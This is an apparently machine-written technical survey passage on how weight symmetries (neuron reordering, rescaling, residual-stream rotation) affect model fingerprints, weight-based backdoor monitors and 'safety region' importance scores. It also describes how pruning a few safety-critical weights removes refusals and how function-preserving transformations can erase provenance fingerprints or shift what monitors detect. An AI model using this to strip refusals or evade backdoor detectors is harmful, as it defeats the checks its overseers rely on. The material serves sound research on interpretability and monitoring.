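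Comparisons of raw weights can also fail when the models are known to be related. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reproduces earlier measurements of the cosine similarity between the full weight vectors of Llama-2-7B and its fine-tuned descendants. The similarity was 0.9985 for Vicuna-1.5-7B but 0.0250 for WizardMath-7B. Yet the paper's own measure, which is invariant to mixing of the query and key dimensions, puts WizardMath closer to Llama-2, at a distance of 0.46, than Vicuna, at 0.86.

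The raw distance between two independently trained models is meaningless until someone has aligned their neurons and, in ReLU networks, the neurons' scales. Alignment algorithms use either weights or activations to search for the ordering of one model's neurons that best matches the other's. Researchers often judge the result by the loss barrier instead of the distance. The loss barrier is how far the loss along a straight line between the two models rises above the values interpolated from the losses at its ends. Tran and colleagues found that whether the barrier disappears in transformers depends on the positional encoding.

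Two models can still be far apart after alignment. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) shows that matching by weights mainly aligns the directions that a matrix stretches most, which are those with the largest singular values. In two convolutional networks, the overall alignment score reached only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, but this was enough to affect the merged models' performance.

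Zhang and Goldstein trained four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Their method detected a relationship between models that shared only a seed, but not between models that shared only a dataset. Closeness in weight space therefore indicates a shared starting point, not shared training data or similar behaviour.

Statistical tests can exploit this. Training is equally likely to produce any order of neurons, so if two models are independent, their neurons should match no better in the stored order than in a random one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses such permutations to test 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Zhang and Goldstein find the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings of shared tokens to the other's, then measure how close that rotation is to a permutation. For unrelated models the rotation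 should be random, which gives a p-value directly. After they replaced a small Qwen model's tokenizer and trained new embeddings from zero on 3.28 billion tokens, the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and 828 of the 896 coordinates matched correctly.

### Monitors that read weight updates

Some safety tools analyze the fine-tuning update, ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use it to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt activates. For the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection in every layer, they compute the 20 output directions in which the update is largest, its top singular vectors. While the model runs, a monitor tracks the cosine similarity between the model's activations and these directions, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside the range seen so far. Across nine setups, it flagged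 between 93% and 100% of outputs produced with a trigger, with false positives below 1%. For models trained to forget a topic, it detected between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

The definition shows which transformations leave the monitor unchanged when applied to both models. Reordering MLP neurons doesn't affect the output directions. Rotating the residual stream rotates both the directions and the activations, so their cosine similarities stay the same, provided the normalization gains were already folded in. Rescaling neurons does change the directions. Suppose an update changes the first neuron's outgoing weights by 2 in one direction and the second neuron's by 1 in a perpendicular direction. If the first neuron's outgoing weights shrink tenfold in both models, its change becomes 0.2, and the second neuron's direction now ranks first. Mixing a head's value dimensions has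 a similar effect on the attention output matrix.

For attention, the monitor can account for the symmetries by using the change in the product W_VW_O. For a SwiGLU layer, it can do so by multiplying each neuron's row of the down-projection update by the norm of that neuron's up-projection weights in the base model. If only one of the two models has been transformed, ΔW consists mostly of that transformation, so the analyst has to align the models first.

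LoRA adapters are a simpler case, because mixing the two factors doesn't change the update. The published base model also fixes most of the other coordinates. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics of ΔW for the query, key, value and output matrices of one layer:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm (the ordinary weight norm of a matrix)
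- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A simple classifier trained on 500 adapters per base model correctly labelled all 100 test adapters for each of three base models. The evaluation assumes the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

All five statistics are invariant to mixing the LoRA factors, but kurtosis would change under a rotation of the residual stream. For example, the entries of the 2 × 2 identity matrix have a kurtosis of 1. Rotating one side by 45° raises it to 2.33, while both singular values stay at 1. This matters for comparing adapters across base models, because kurtosis was the best single statistic for Llama.

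*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also computes norms and singular values from the product, but adds a measure that is not invariant, the logarithm of the ratio between the two factors' norms. Multiplying one factor by 10 and dividing the other by 10 shifts this logarithm by 4.6 without changing the adapter's function.

The two studies differ on which invariant statistics are useful. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, simple norms of the product separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm was the weakest of their five statistics. Used alone, it ranked a backdoored and a clean adapter correctly only 57% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The norm probably did poorly there because the size of an update also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and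 an invariant norm still reflects both.

### Fingerprints and the Pangu dispute

Whether one model descends from another matters for licensing, liability and tracing a dangerous model to its source. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI used weight statistics to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In the group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) computed the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gave four sequences of numbers per model. They standardized each sequence to mean zero and variance one, then correlated it with the matching sequence from the other model. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen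 model, meaning that it had expanded it into a larger model and continued training.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had its own innovations in architecture (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*). It also said its developers had followed the licence terms of any third-party open-source code. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not reach HonestAGI or establish who was behind it. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists a report that a former employee also claimed Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

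The average entry of a matrix is usually close to zero, so the standard deviation is roughly the matrix's norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. Normalizing across layers removes a factor common to all layers, but not factors that differ between layers, and general mixing inside an attention head also changes the norms. The formula therefore supports only part of the claim by Yoon and colleagues that their fingerprint is robust to rescaling, permutation and linear projection.

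Zhang, Xu and Zheng avoid this by using products of the query and key weight matrices. Mixing the internal dimensions doesn't change W_QW_Kᵀ. If the mixing matrix is C, W_QᵀW_K becomes CᵀW_QᵀW_KC⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Their fingerprint is the 256 largest singular values of the first product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the second, in each of the first eight layers. To test it, they mixed the query and key dimensions in eight layers of the small model OPT-1.3B. The absolute changes to the query weights added up to 4.8 million, but the logits changed by at most 0.000255 and the fingerprint by 0.0259. Their threshold for calling two models related is 24.

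The table assumes that the analyst has folded the normalization gains into the weights of both models, because moving the gains changes all the weight-based values.

| Fingerprint | Residual stream rotated | Query and key dimensions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each matrix | nearly unchanged | changes |
| Query-times-key values | unchanged | unchanged |
| CKA of residual stream activations | unchanged | unchanged |

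CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs two models represent similarly. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that CKA is invariant to reordering, rotation and uniform scaling of the activations, but notes that it is not generally invariant to scaling each coordinate separately. Its weakness in provenance work is false positives, as *FNF* (2026) reports high CKA similarity even for clearly unrelated models.

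A more invariant fingerprint can therefore be less accurate. On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein report an accuracy of 0.996 for the standard-deviation fingerprint and 0.892 for a CKA-based one. But they note that none of the benchmark's models has had its attention dimensions transformed, so the benchmark doesn't test the standard-deviation fingerprint where it is weakest. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make function-preserving changes that erase a fingerprint that isn't invariant. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) treats permutation invariance as a requirement for this reason, since reordering a model's parameters takes little compute and no retraining.

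This weakness does little to help Huawei's case, because a function-preserving change can hide a relationship between two models but is unlikely to create a close match by accident. The more serious problem is that comparisons among twelve models can't establish how often independently trained models of similar design reach a correlation of 0.927. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin. The query-times-key fingerprint also has a calibration problem. Unrelated models scored at least 34.5 against Llama-2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, but one heavily pruned descendant of Llama-2 scored 23.25, just under the threshold of 24.

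For some forensic questions, the evidence lies in properties of the weights that reparameterization can change. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Will DePue of Unemployment Labs recovered traces of initial values from published weights and searched for hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released by four Chinese companies since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. DePue writes that this shows how the weights were created and supports, but does not prove, the inference that the same chips were used for training. The trace is in the weights and not in the function they compute, so a company could remove it without changing the function by rotating or rescaling the weights before release. Finding no trace therefore would not show that a company had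 used other chips.

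## Importance scores and the search for safety regions

An importance score rates each weight or neuron by how much it matters to a behaviour, whereas a weight norm gives one number for a whole matrix or model. Safety researchers use importance scores to look for a *safety region*, a small set of weights or neurons that is responsible for a model's refusals. Developers who found one could freeze it during fine-tuning or strengthen it with little compute, and attackers could delete it.

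*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure that several later studies reuse. The procedure scored each weight of Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful requests paired with refusals, and again on ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary use. Removing less than 3% of the weights this way raised the attack success rate close to 100%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing the top safety weights regardless of their rank for ordinary use also ended the refusals, but accuracy dropped to about 35%.

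The scores were much less useful for defence. When Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on 50 harmless examples, attacks still succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 91% when they froze nothing. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

These results are about the tested model's behaviour, so they hold for that model regardless of how the scores work. But the choice of score determines whether the procedure would pick the same weights in another copy that computes the same function.

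### Six scores and one rescaling

Pruning papers write a layer as Wx, so row i of W holds the weights into output i. (Earlier sections put x on the left, which swaps rows and columns.) In this notation, neuron j of a SwiGLU layer has gate weights g and up-projection weights u in row j of their respective matrices, and outgoing weights d in column j of the down-projection. Its activation is h = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), and it adds h·d to the residual stream. Multiplying u by α and dividing d by α multiplies h by α and leaves h·d unchanged.

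*Magnitude* is the absolute value of a weight. It grows by a factor of α throughout row j of the up-projection and shrinks by a factor of α throughout column j of the down-projection.

*Mean activation* is the average absolute value of h over sample texts, so it grows by a factor of α. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a variant that averages the difference between a neuron's activations in an aligned and an unaligned model. If a compression tool has rescaled neurons in only one of the two models, the rescaling looks like a difference in safety.

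*SNIP* multiplies a weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it and takes the absolute value. To a first approximation, this is how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight and its gradient scale in opposite directions, as in the one-neuron network, so the score stays the same in both matrices.

*Wanda* multiplies the absolute value of a weight by the norm of the input it acts on, collected over many tokens. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a compression method. In large models a few features are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. The rescaling doesn't change Wanda's scores in the down-projection, because the input to column j is h, which grows by the same factor as the weights shrink. But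 it multiplies every score in row j of the up-projection by α, because the input there is the residual stream, which doesn't change.

The *removal effect* is the change in the model's output when an analyst deletes the neuron. Deleting the neuron removes the vector h·d, which is the same in both copies.

A *probe coefficient* is the weight that a linear classifier gives to the neuron's activation, for example a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Raising α can lower or raise this coefficient, depending on how the analyst trains the classifier. Suppose the activation is α for harmful prompts and −α for harmless ones, and the classifier is trained to predict 1 and −1 with squared loss plus a penalty of λ times the squared coefficient. The coefficient that minimizes this total is α/(α² + λ). With λ = 0.01, raising α from 1 to 10 lowers the coefficient from 0.99 to 0.10.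 With λ = 1,000, the same change raises it from 0.0010 to 0.0091.

All the entries in this table follow from the definitions:

| Score | Row j of the up-projection | Column j of the down-projection | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | × α | ÷ α | within rows of the up-projection only |
| Mean activation | × α (one score per neuron) | – | none |
| SNIP | unchanged | unchanged | all |
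| Wanda | × α | unchanged | within rows |
| Removal effect on the output | unchanged (one score per neuron) | – | all |
| Probe coefficient | anything from ÷ α to × α (one score per neuron) | – | none |

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another score, which multiplies a weight's standard deviation σ by the gradient of a judge model's safety rating instead of the usual loss. A single weight in a single checkpoint has no spread, so σ must be computed over a group of weights, and the choice of group determines whether the score is invariant. If the group is one row of the up-projection, rescaling row j by α multiplies its σ by α, which cancels the smaller gradient. If the group is the whole matrix, σ barely changes and the scores in row j shrink by a factor of nearly α.

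Qi and colleagues added noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as ranked by each score. Attack success on a set of harmful requests rose from 15.3% to 59.1% with their score, 37.6% with SNIP, 36.8% with Wanda and 32.4% with the gradient alone. Noise on random weights gave 15.6%. SNIP has better invariance than Wanda, but its result was only 0.8 percentage points higher on this model. The new score differs from SNIP in both σ and the judge, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. The test itself may also depend on how the weights are scaled. If the noise has the same absolute size for every weight, it does the most damage where gradients are large, and rescaling a neuron changes which weights have large gradients.

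### Ranking within a row or across the matrix

Wanda's invariance depends on which weights the analyst compares. Suppose an up-projection has two neurons with two weights each, and the Wanda scores are (3, 1) for the first neuron and (4, 2) for the second. An analyst who wants the top half can take the highest-scoring weight from each neuron or the two highest-scoring weights in the matrix. Both rules select the weights that score 3 and 4. If the first neuron's incoming weights grow tenfold, its scores become (30, 10). The first rule still selects the same weights, but the second now selects both of the first neuron's weights.

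Sun and colleagues rank weights within rows because it worked better, and invariance under rescaling is a by-product. In language models, ranking within rows consistently beat ranking across a layer, for both magnitude and Wanda scores, but they found no such pattern in image classifiers.

Wei and colleagues rank weights within rows for both their safety list and their ordinary-use list, so their selection is invariant under rescaling with either SNIP or Wanda. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) describe the same method as taking the top scores within each weight matrix, which would make the Wanda version depend on scale. But they also write that they follow the original implementations, so their code may rank within rows.

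Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, use the scores to repair vision-language models after pruning. Pruning half of Qwen2.5-VL's weights with Wanda raised its average attack success rate from 1.88% to 14.47%. Restoring about two in every million of the pruned weights lowered the rate to 11.02%. Like Wei and colleagues, they use a formula that ranks weights sharing an index i, but in the text they call i a layer instead of a row. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) also uses Wanda's formula and subtracts weights that matter for ordinary use.

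When weights are ranked across the whole matrix, scaling a neuron's incoming weights up or down by a large factor removes the neuron from the safety region, even if it is essential for refusals. If the weights grow, all of them enter the top list for safety, but they also enter the top list for ordinary use, so the subtraction removes them. If the weights shrink, they enter neither list. Ranking within rows prevents both outcomes.

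Some scores give each row a single value, so they cannot be used to compare weights within a row. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) summed Wanda scores over each row and ranked all the rows of a model in one list. They compared this ranking with those from other scores, including mean activation, and from two attribution methods that trace an output back through the network. To test each ranking, they set the bottom 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B to zero and measured perplexity, which should stay low if those rows are unimportant.

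| Score | Rank correlation, 8 vs 128 sample texts | Perplexity without the bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed over rows | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |

The most reproducible ranking was the worst at identifying which neurons the model can do without. Both of the scores that failed grow with α for rows of the up-projection, so a neuron's rank depends partly on an arbitrary scaling factor. Scale is a plausible cause of the failure, but the experiment didn't vary it. Another possible cause is that summing over a row discards the within-row comparison that made Wanda effective. An analyst could separate these explanations by rescaling every up-projection row to the same norm and ranking the neurons again.

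### Removing a unit that is not well defined

The removal effect is the most direct of the six scores. It is invariant under rescaling if the analyst measures it as the change in the residual stream or the output, which is the same in both copies. The change in the neuron's own activation is not invariant, because rescaling multiplies it by α.

Removal also requires the deleted unit to be the same in both copies. An MLP neuron meets this condition because only its order and scale are free. A single dimension of an attention head may not meet it, because in models with rotary position encoding, a function-preserving transformation can rotate each pair of query dimensions together with the matching pair of key dimensions, which mixes the two dimensions in each pair. SafeNeuron, one of the methods that Li and colleagues test, scores such dimensions: it removes rows or columns of the query, key,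 value, up- and down-projection matrices and measures how much an internal representation changes.

If a token attends to itself and has query (1, 0) and key (1, 0) in one such pair, that pair contributes 1 to the attention score. Rotating both vectors by 45° turns each into about (0.71, 0.71), and the contribution is still 1.

| Removed from the query | Drop in the score before rotation | Drop after rotation |
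|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second dimension | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Before the rotation, the first dimension looks essential and the second useless, but afterwards they look equally important. Only the effect of removing both together is invariant. On the value side, any invertible mixing of the dimensions preserves the function, so the smallest well-defined unit there is the whole head. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* starts with whole heads. It multiplies a head's query, key or value matrix by a tiny number and measures how the model's response to harmful prompts changes. This result doesn't depend on the basis chosen for the head's internal dimensions. The method then scores single weights inside the chosen heads, and those scores do depend on the basis.

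Eswar and colleagues remove rows from every matrix, including attention matrices and the down-projection, whose rows correspond to coordinates of the residual stream that a rotation would mix. But when they looked for rows that suppress refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of those chosen by relevance propagation were in the gate or up-projection, so most of the units they removed in that experiment were well defined.

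### Ten datasets, one set of weights

A safety region that belongs to the model should not depend on which harmful prompts the analyst uses to find it. Li and colleagues tested this by running each of four methods on ten datasets. They measured overlap as the number of weights or neurons in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. They then repeated the measurement after removing the weights or neurons that also ranked high for ordinary instructions.

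| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap after removing the ordinary-use region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 | entries of LoRA factors | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, on Mistral | entries of LoRA factors | 0.01 | 0.001 |

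Li and colleagues count SNIP and Wanda as one method. The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive layers, but they could not reproduce its final step. The overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most settings. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset.

The overlap is low for something meant to be a fixed part of the model, but it is far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have practically nothing in common. The measure is also strict, because one unusual dataset can remove many weights from the intersection. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. SafeNeuron's overlap on Llama-3-8B, measured after removing the ordinary-use region, fell by 23.7% when Li and colleagues added the tenth, original dataset last, compared with 3.3% when they added one of the nine last.

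This experiment varies the data but not the parameterization. For SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron, it uses the same weights with every dataset, so arbitrary scales or rotations cannot explain why the regions differ. The results show that the regions are unstable but do not identify the cause.

High overlap would not have shown that a score is sound, either. Magnitude ignores the data, so its overlap across datasets is exactly 1, yet rescaling can change it by any factor. Magnitude is also one of the two factors in Wanda's formula, which probably helps explain why Wanda's overlap is higher than SNIP's. The results of Eswar and colleagues support this, since Wanda's ranking hardly changed with the sample texts but was still a bad guide to what mattered.

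Low overlap also doesn't show that the selected weights are the wrong ones. Eswar and colleagues found that their two attribution methods shared only 3–6% of the top 1% of rows for refusal. Yet setting the rows selected by either method to zero in Llama-3.1-8B raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%, from 49% for the hateful ones. For hateful requests, zeroing one of these selections gave a refusal rate of 81% in a rerun, while zeroing random rows from the same layers gave 27% on average. The choice of rows therefore matters, but largely different selections can work. If refusal is this redundant, a search that starts from slightly different data could end at a different but equally effective region.

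### The largest entries of LoRA factors

Unlike the other methods, NLSR may have used a parameterization that varied along with the data. It trains a LoRA adapter to make a model safer, reduces the adapter's rank, and defines the safety region as the 20% of entries with the largest absolute values in each of the two factors. Each dataset therefore produces new factors.

The size of an entry in a LoRA factor has no fixed meaning, because replacing U with UG and V with G⁻¹V, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the product UV unchanged. Here is an example with two internal dimensions:

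| | U | V | UV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) |
| With G = diag(0.1, 1) | rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) |

The largest entry of U moves from the first row to the second, although the adapter computes the same function. An analyst who protects the largest entry would protect weights that write to a different output in each case. More generally, scaling can put the largest entries of U in any nonzero column, and a rotation can spread one large entry over several columns.

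LoRA training normally starts with one factor random and the other zero, so the random draw largely sets the internal dimensions. Two runs that start from the same draw may remain comparable entry by entry, but runs from different draws need not be. This could explain some of the instability on Mistral. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ten unrelated selections of 20% would have an overlap of about 0.0000001, far below Mistral's 0.01. However, two runs that selected entries at random would be enough to lower the overlap to about 0.01 if the other eight agreed about as well as the ten on Qwen2.5 did.

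To find out, researchers could train two adapters on the same data from different random draws. If the overlap is low even then, the data are not the main problem. They could also rank the entries of UV, which do not depend on G.

### NeST and the probe coefficient

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use probes to choose neurons and train only those. For each prompt, they record the outputs of the gate and up-projection matrices and keep each neuron's largest value over all tokens. They train a linear probe in each layer to separate harmful from benign prompts using these values. They then select neurons whose probe coefficient is positive and more than about three standard deviations above the layer's mean coefficient. They group selected neurons with similar activations into clusters, and training adds one shared vector to the incoming weights of every neuron in a cluster.

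Across ten text models, this reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) from 44.5% to 1.1% while training about 0.4 million parameters per model. Full fine-tuning reduced the rate to 1.0% but trained 7.6 billion parameters.

Standardizing within a layer removes a scale factor that all its neurons share. If every activation doubles and the probe has no penalty, every coefficient halves along with the mean and standard deviation, so the standardized scores don't change. Standardizing doesn't remove factors that differ between neurons. Suppose a layer's coefficients have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A neuron with a coefficient of 1 is far below the threshold, but if its activations shrink tenfold, a fully trained probe without a penalty gives it a coefficient of about 10 and NeST selects it. NeST no longer selects a neuron with a coefficient of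 5 if its activations grow tenfold. With a strong penalty or short training, the effects would reverse. This applies only to the up-projection, because rescaling the gate would change the function.

The sign of a neuron's up-projection output is also arbitrary. The output enters the layer linearly, so flipping the signs of both the neuron's up-projection weights and its outgoing weights preserves the function. A neuron that was strongly positive on harmful prompts then becomes strongly negative, and NeST can exclude it because it requires a positive coefficient. Taking the largest value over tokens makes this worse. If a neuron's outputs on a prompt are −5 and 1, the probe receives 1. After the flip, the outputs are 5 and −1, and the probe receives 5.

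Behrouzi and colleagues report that the selected neurons are stable. The overlap between two selections was 76.8% on average for different random seeds of the probe and 90.2% for different harmful datasets. As in the study by Li and colleagues, the weights stayed the same, so these figures don't measure the effect of rescaling. A logistic probe with a unique best solution would reach it from any seed if training ran long enough, so the differences between seeds suggest that the coefficients depend partly on where training stopped. The stopping point also helps determine whether a rescaled neuron's coefficient rises or falls.

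Scale also affects the training stage. The clustering uses plain distances between activation profiles, so it tends to separate neurons that respond to the same prompts at different strengths. Within a cluster, if a neuron's outgoing weights are a tenth as large, the shared vector has a tenth of the effect on the output, and if their sign is flipped, the effect is reversed.

Dividing each neuron's pooled values by their standard deviation across prompts before training the probe would partly fix the problem, because the coefficients would no longer depend on the scale of the up-projection. To handle sign flips, the method could pool absolute values in the up-projection, so that a flip doesn't change the probe's input.

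It is less clear how much the exact selection matters for safety. Average attack success was 1.1% with a threshold of three standard deviations, 0.54% with a threshold of two, which admits many more neurons, and 3.7% with a threshold of four. A stricter test would train the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Qi and colleagues ran this kind of control for their own score, updating 1% of the weights of the base version of Llama-3-8B on safety data. Attack success fell from 41.2% to 7.4% when they updated the selected weights, but only to 34.8% when they updated random ones.

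## The coordinates of the residual stream and of attention heads

Changing a transformer's weights without changing the function it computes can only reorder or rescale its MLP neurons, but it can mix the coordinates of the residual stream. If a researcher reports that dimension 1,512 of the stream responds to harmful prompts, someone else can rotate the stream without changing any output, and dimension 1,512 will then hold a mixture of all the old dimensions. However, in models as their developers release them, a few stream coordinates have values many times larger than the rest, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary.

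### Rotating a transformer step by step

For a model with RMSNorm and an orthogonal matrix Q, the rotation takes three steps:

1. Multiply each matrix that reads from the stream by the gains of the normalization before it, and set those gains to 1.
2. Multiply the embedding matrix, and every matrix that writes to the stream, by Q on the right.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream, including the output head, by Qᵀ on the left.

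The proof by Ashkboos and colleagues in *SliceGPT* follows the stream through the network. The embedding now produces XQ instead of X, and normalization gives its old output rotated by Q. The Qᵀ in the next matrix cancels the Q, so the layer computes the same result Z as before. Its output matrix writes this result as ZQ, and the stream becomes (X + Z)Q. The same argument applies to every later layer, until the output head cancels the last Q. As *GLF-Q* (2026) shows for vision transformers, the small constant in RMSNorm does not affect this argument, because it is added to the mean square, which rotation does not change.

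Here is an example with a two-dimensional stream, gains of (2, 1) and a neuron with weights (1, 1), which become (2, 1) after folding:

| | Original | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Stream vector | (10, 2) | (8.49, −5.66) |
| After RMSNorm | (1.39, 0.28) | (1.18, −0.78) |
| Neuron's weights, gains folded in | (2, 1) | (2.12, −0.71) |
| Neuron's input | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Direction of the old first coordinate | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
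| Projection onto that direction | 10 | 10 |

Without the first step, the neuron's input in the rotated copy would be 3.33, because the gains would scale the wrong directions. The last two rows show that no coordinate of the rotated stream vector is 10, but the vector still has a component of 10 along the same direction, which now lies between the axes.

### Compression methods that rotate real models

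Engineers rotate language models to remove *outlier dimensions*, the coordinates with unusually large values. Rounding to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, so one huge entry stretches the scale and most other entries round to zero. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al.) uses a randomized Hadamard matrix as Q. The entries of this matrix all have the same absolute value, so it spreads each coordinate evenly across all coordinates. This removes the outliers without changing the full-precision output.

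With QuaRot quantizing weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.10, compared with 5.47 at full precision. SmoothQuant, which moves scale between activations and weights but doesn't rotate them, gave 83.12. Part of that gap comes from QuaRot's better method of rounding the weights, but with plain rounding QuaRot still reached 8.37.

Rotated copies that agree at full precision can differ greatly after rounding. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) tested 100 random rotations of Llama-2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations. The best and worst rotations differed by 13 percentage points in average accuracy on reasoning tasks, and the gap was 6 points when only random Hadamard matrices were used. *SpinQuant* therefore trains the rotation. A test result for one 4-bit copy may not hold for another, even if both came from the same model.

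*SliceGPT* narrows the residual stream by rotating it onto its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the activations' size they account for, and deleting the lowest-ranked ones. Slicing Llama-2-70B by 25% raised its perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60. A simpler baseline, which deleted the weight columns with the smallest norms, raised perplexity into the thousands after only a few columns.

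A direction with small activations can still matter if later layers are very sensitive to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) therefore combines the size of the activations along a direction with the effect of a small change in that direction on the output probabilities. Pruning by 30% raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 11.76 to 30.14 with this method and to 57.17 with SliceGPT. By the paper's formula, both quantities rotate with the stream, so the method would delete the same directions from any rotated copy of the model.

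The hidden neurons of an MLP are different because the earlier weights cannot absorb a rotation there, so the model has to perform it while running. *SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a Hadamard rotation at this point can still leave a distribution that is hard to round. For one token in Llama-2-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 had a value of 1,510. The rotation turns this into about +14.4 in half of the coordinates and −14.4 in the other half, with almost nothing in between. Flipping signs so that the large neuron's contribution is positive in every coordinate lowered the perplexity of a 4-bit Llama-3-70B from 6.16 to 5.88. Both perplexities are for a rounding scale that need not be centred on zero. On a centred scale, the flips would not make the rounding any finer, because they don't change the largest absolute value.

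The symmetry has uses beyond compression. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) combines it with rotations inside attention heads and reorderings of MLP neurons for private inference. *ARO* (2026) builds on it to design an optimizer.

### Why trained models have special coordinates anyway

If the axes of a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates were random directions, a large feature would spread over all of them. A feature of size 20 would add about 0.56 to a typical coordinate. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6 somewhere in a test batch. The paper says such a model has a *privileged basis*, meaning that its coordinate axes differ statistically from random directions.

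To avoid relying on a threshold, they measure kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The same is true of a sum of features with random directions. If 1,279 coordinates follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

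Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens. The average was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, where the kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before rotation and was about 3 in all of them afterwards.

A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 or less doesn't rule one out. For example, the rotated token that Gim and colleagues describe has a kurtosis close to 1 because its coordinates form two tight clusters.

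Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **LayerNorm** treats coordinates separately through its gains and also subtracts their mean. They trained a model with a single shared gain and no mean subtraction. It performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.
- **Rounding error in the trained model** could make some axes work better than others. They rotated the trained model, and its loss of about 3.02 changed by less than it does between random seeds.
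- **Rounding error during training** could have a similar effect. They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. It learned just as well. The stream's kurtosis was now about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own calculations.
- **Agreement between layers** seems to matter. When every read and write had its own random rotation, the model again learned equally well, but only slight tails remained.

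The special axes therefore follow the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights, and the model can work without these axes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that they come from the Adam optimizer, which scales the update to each weight separately, but don't claim to have proved it.

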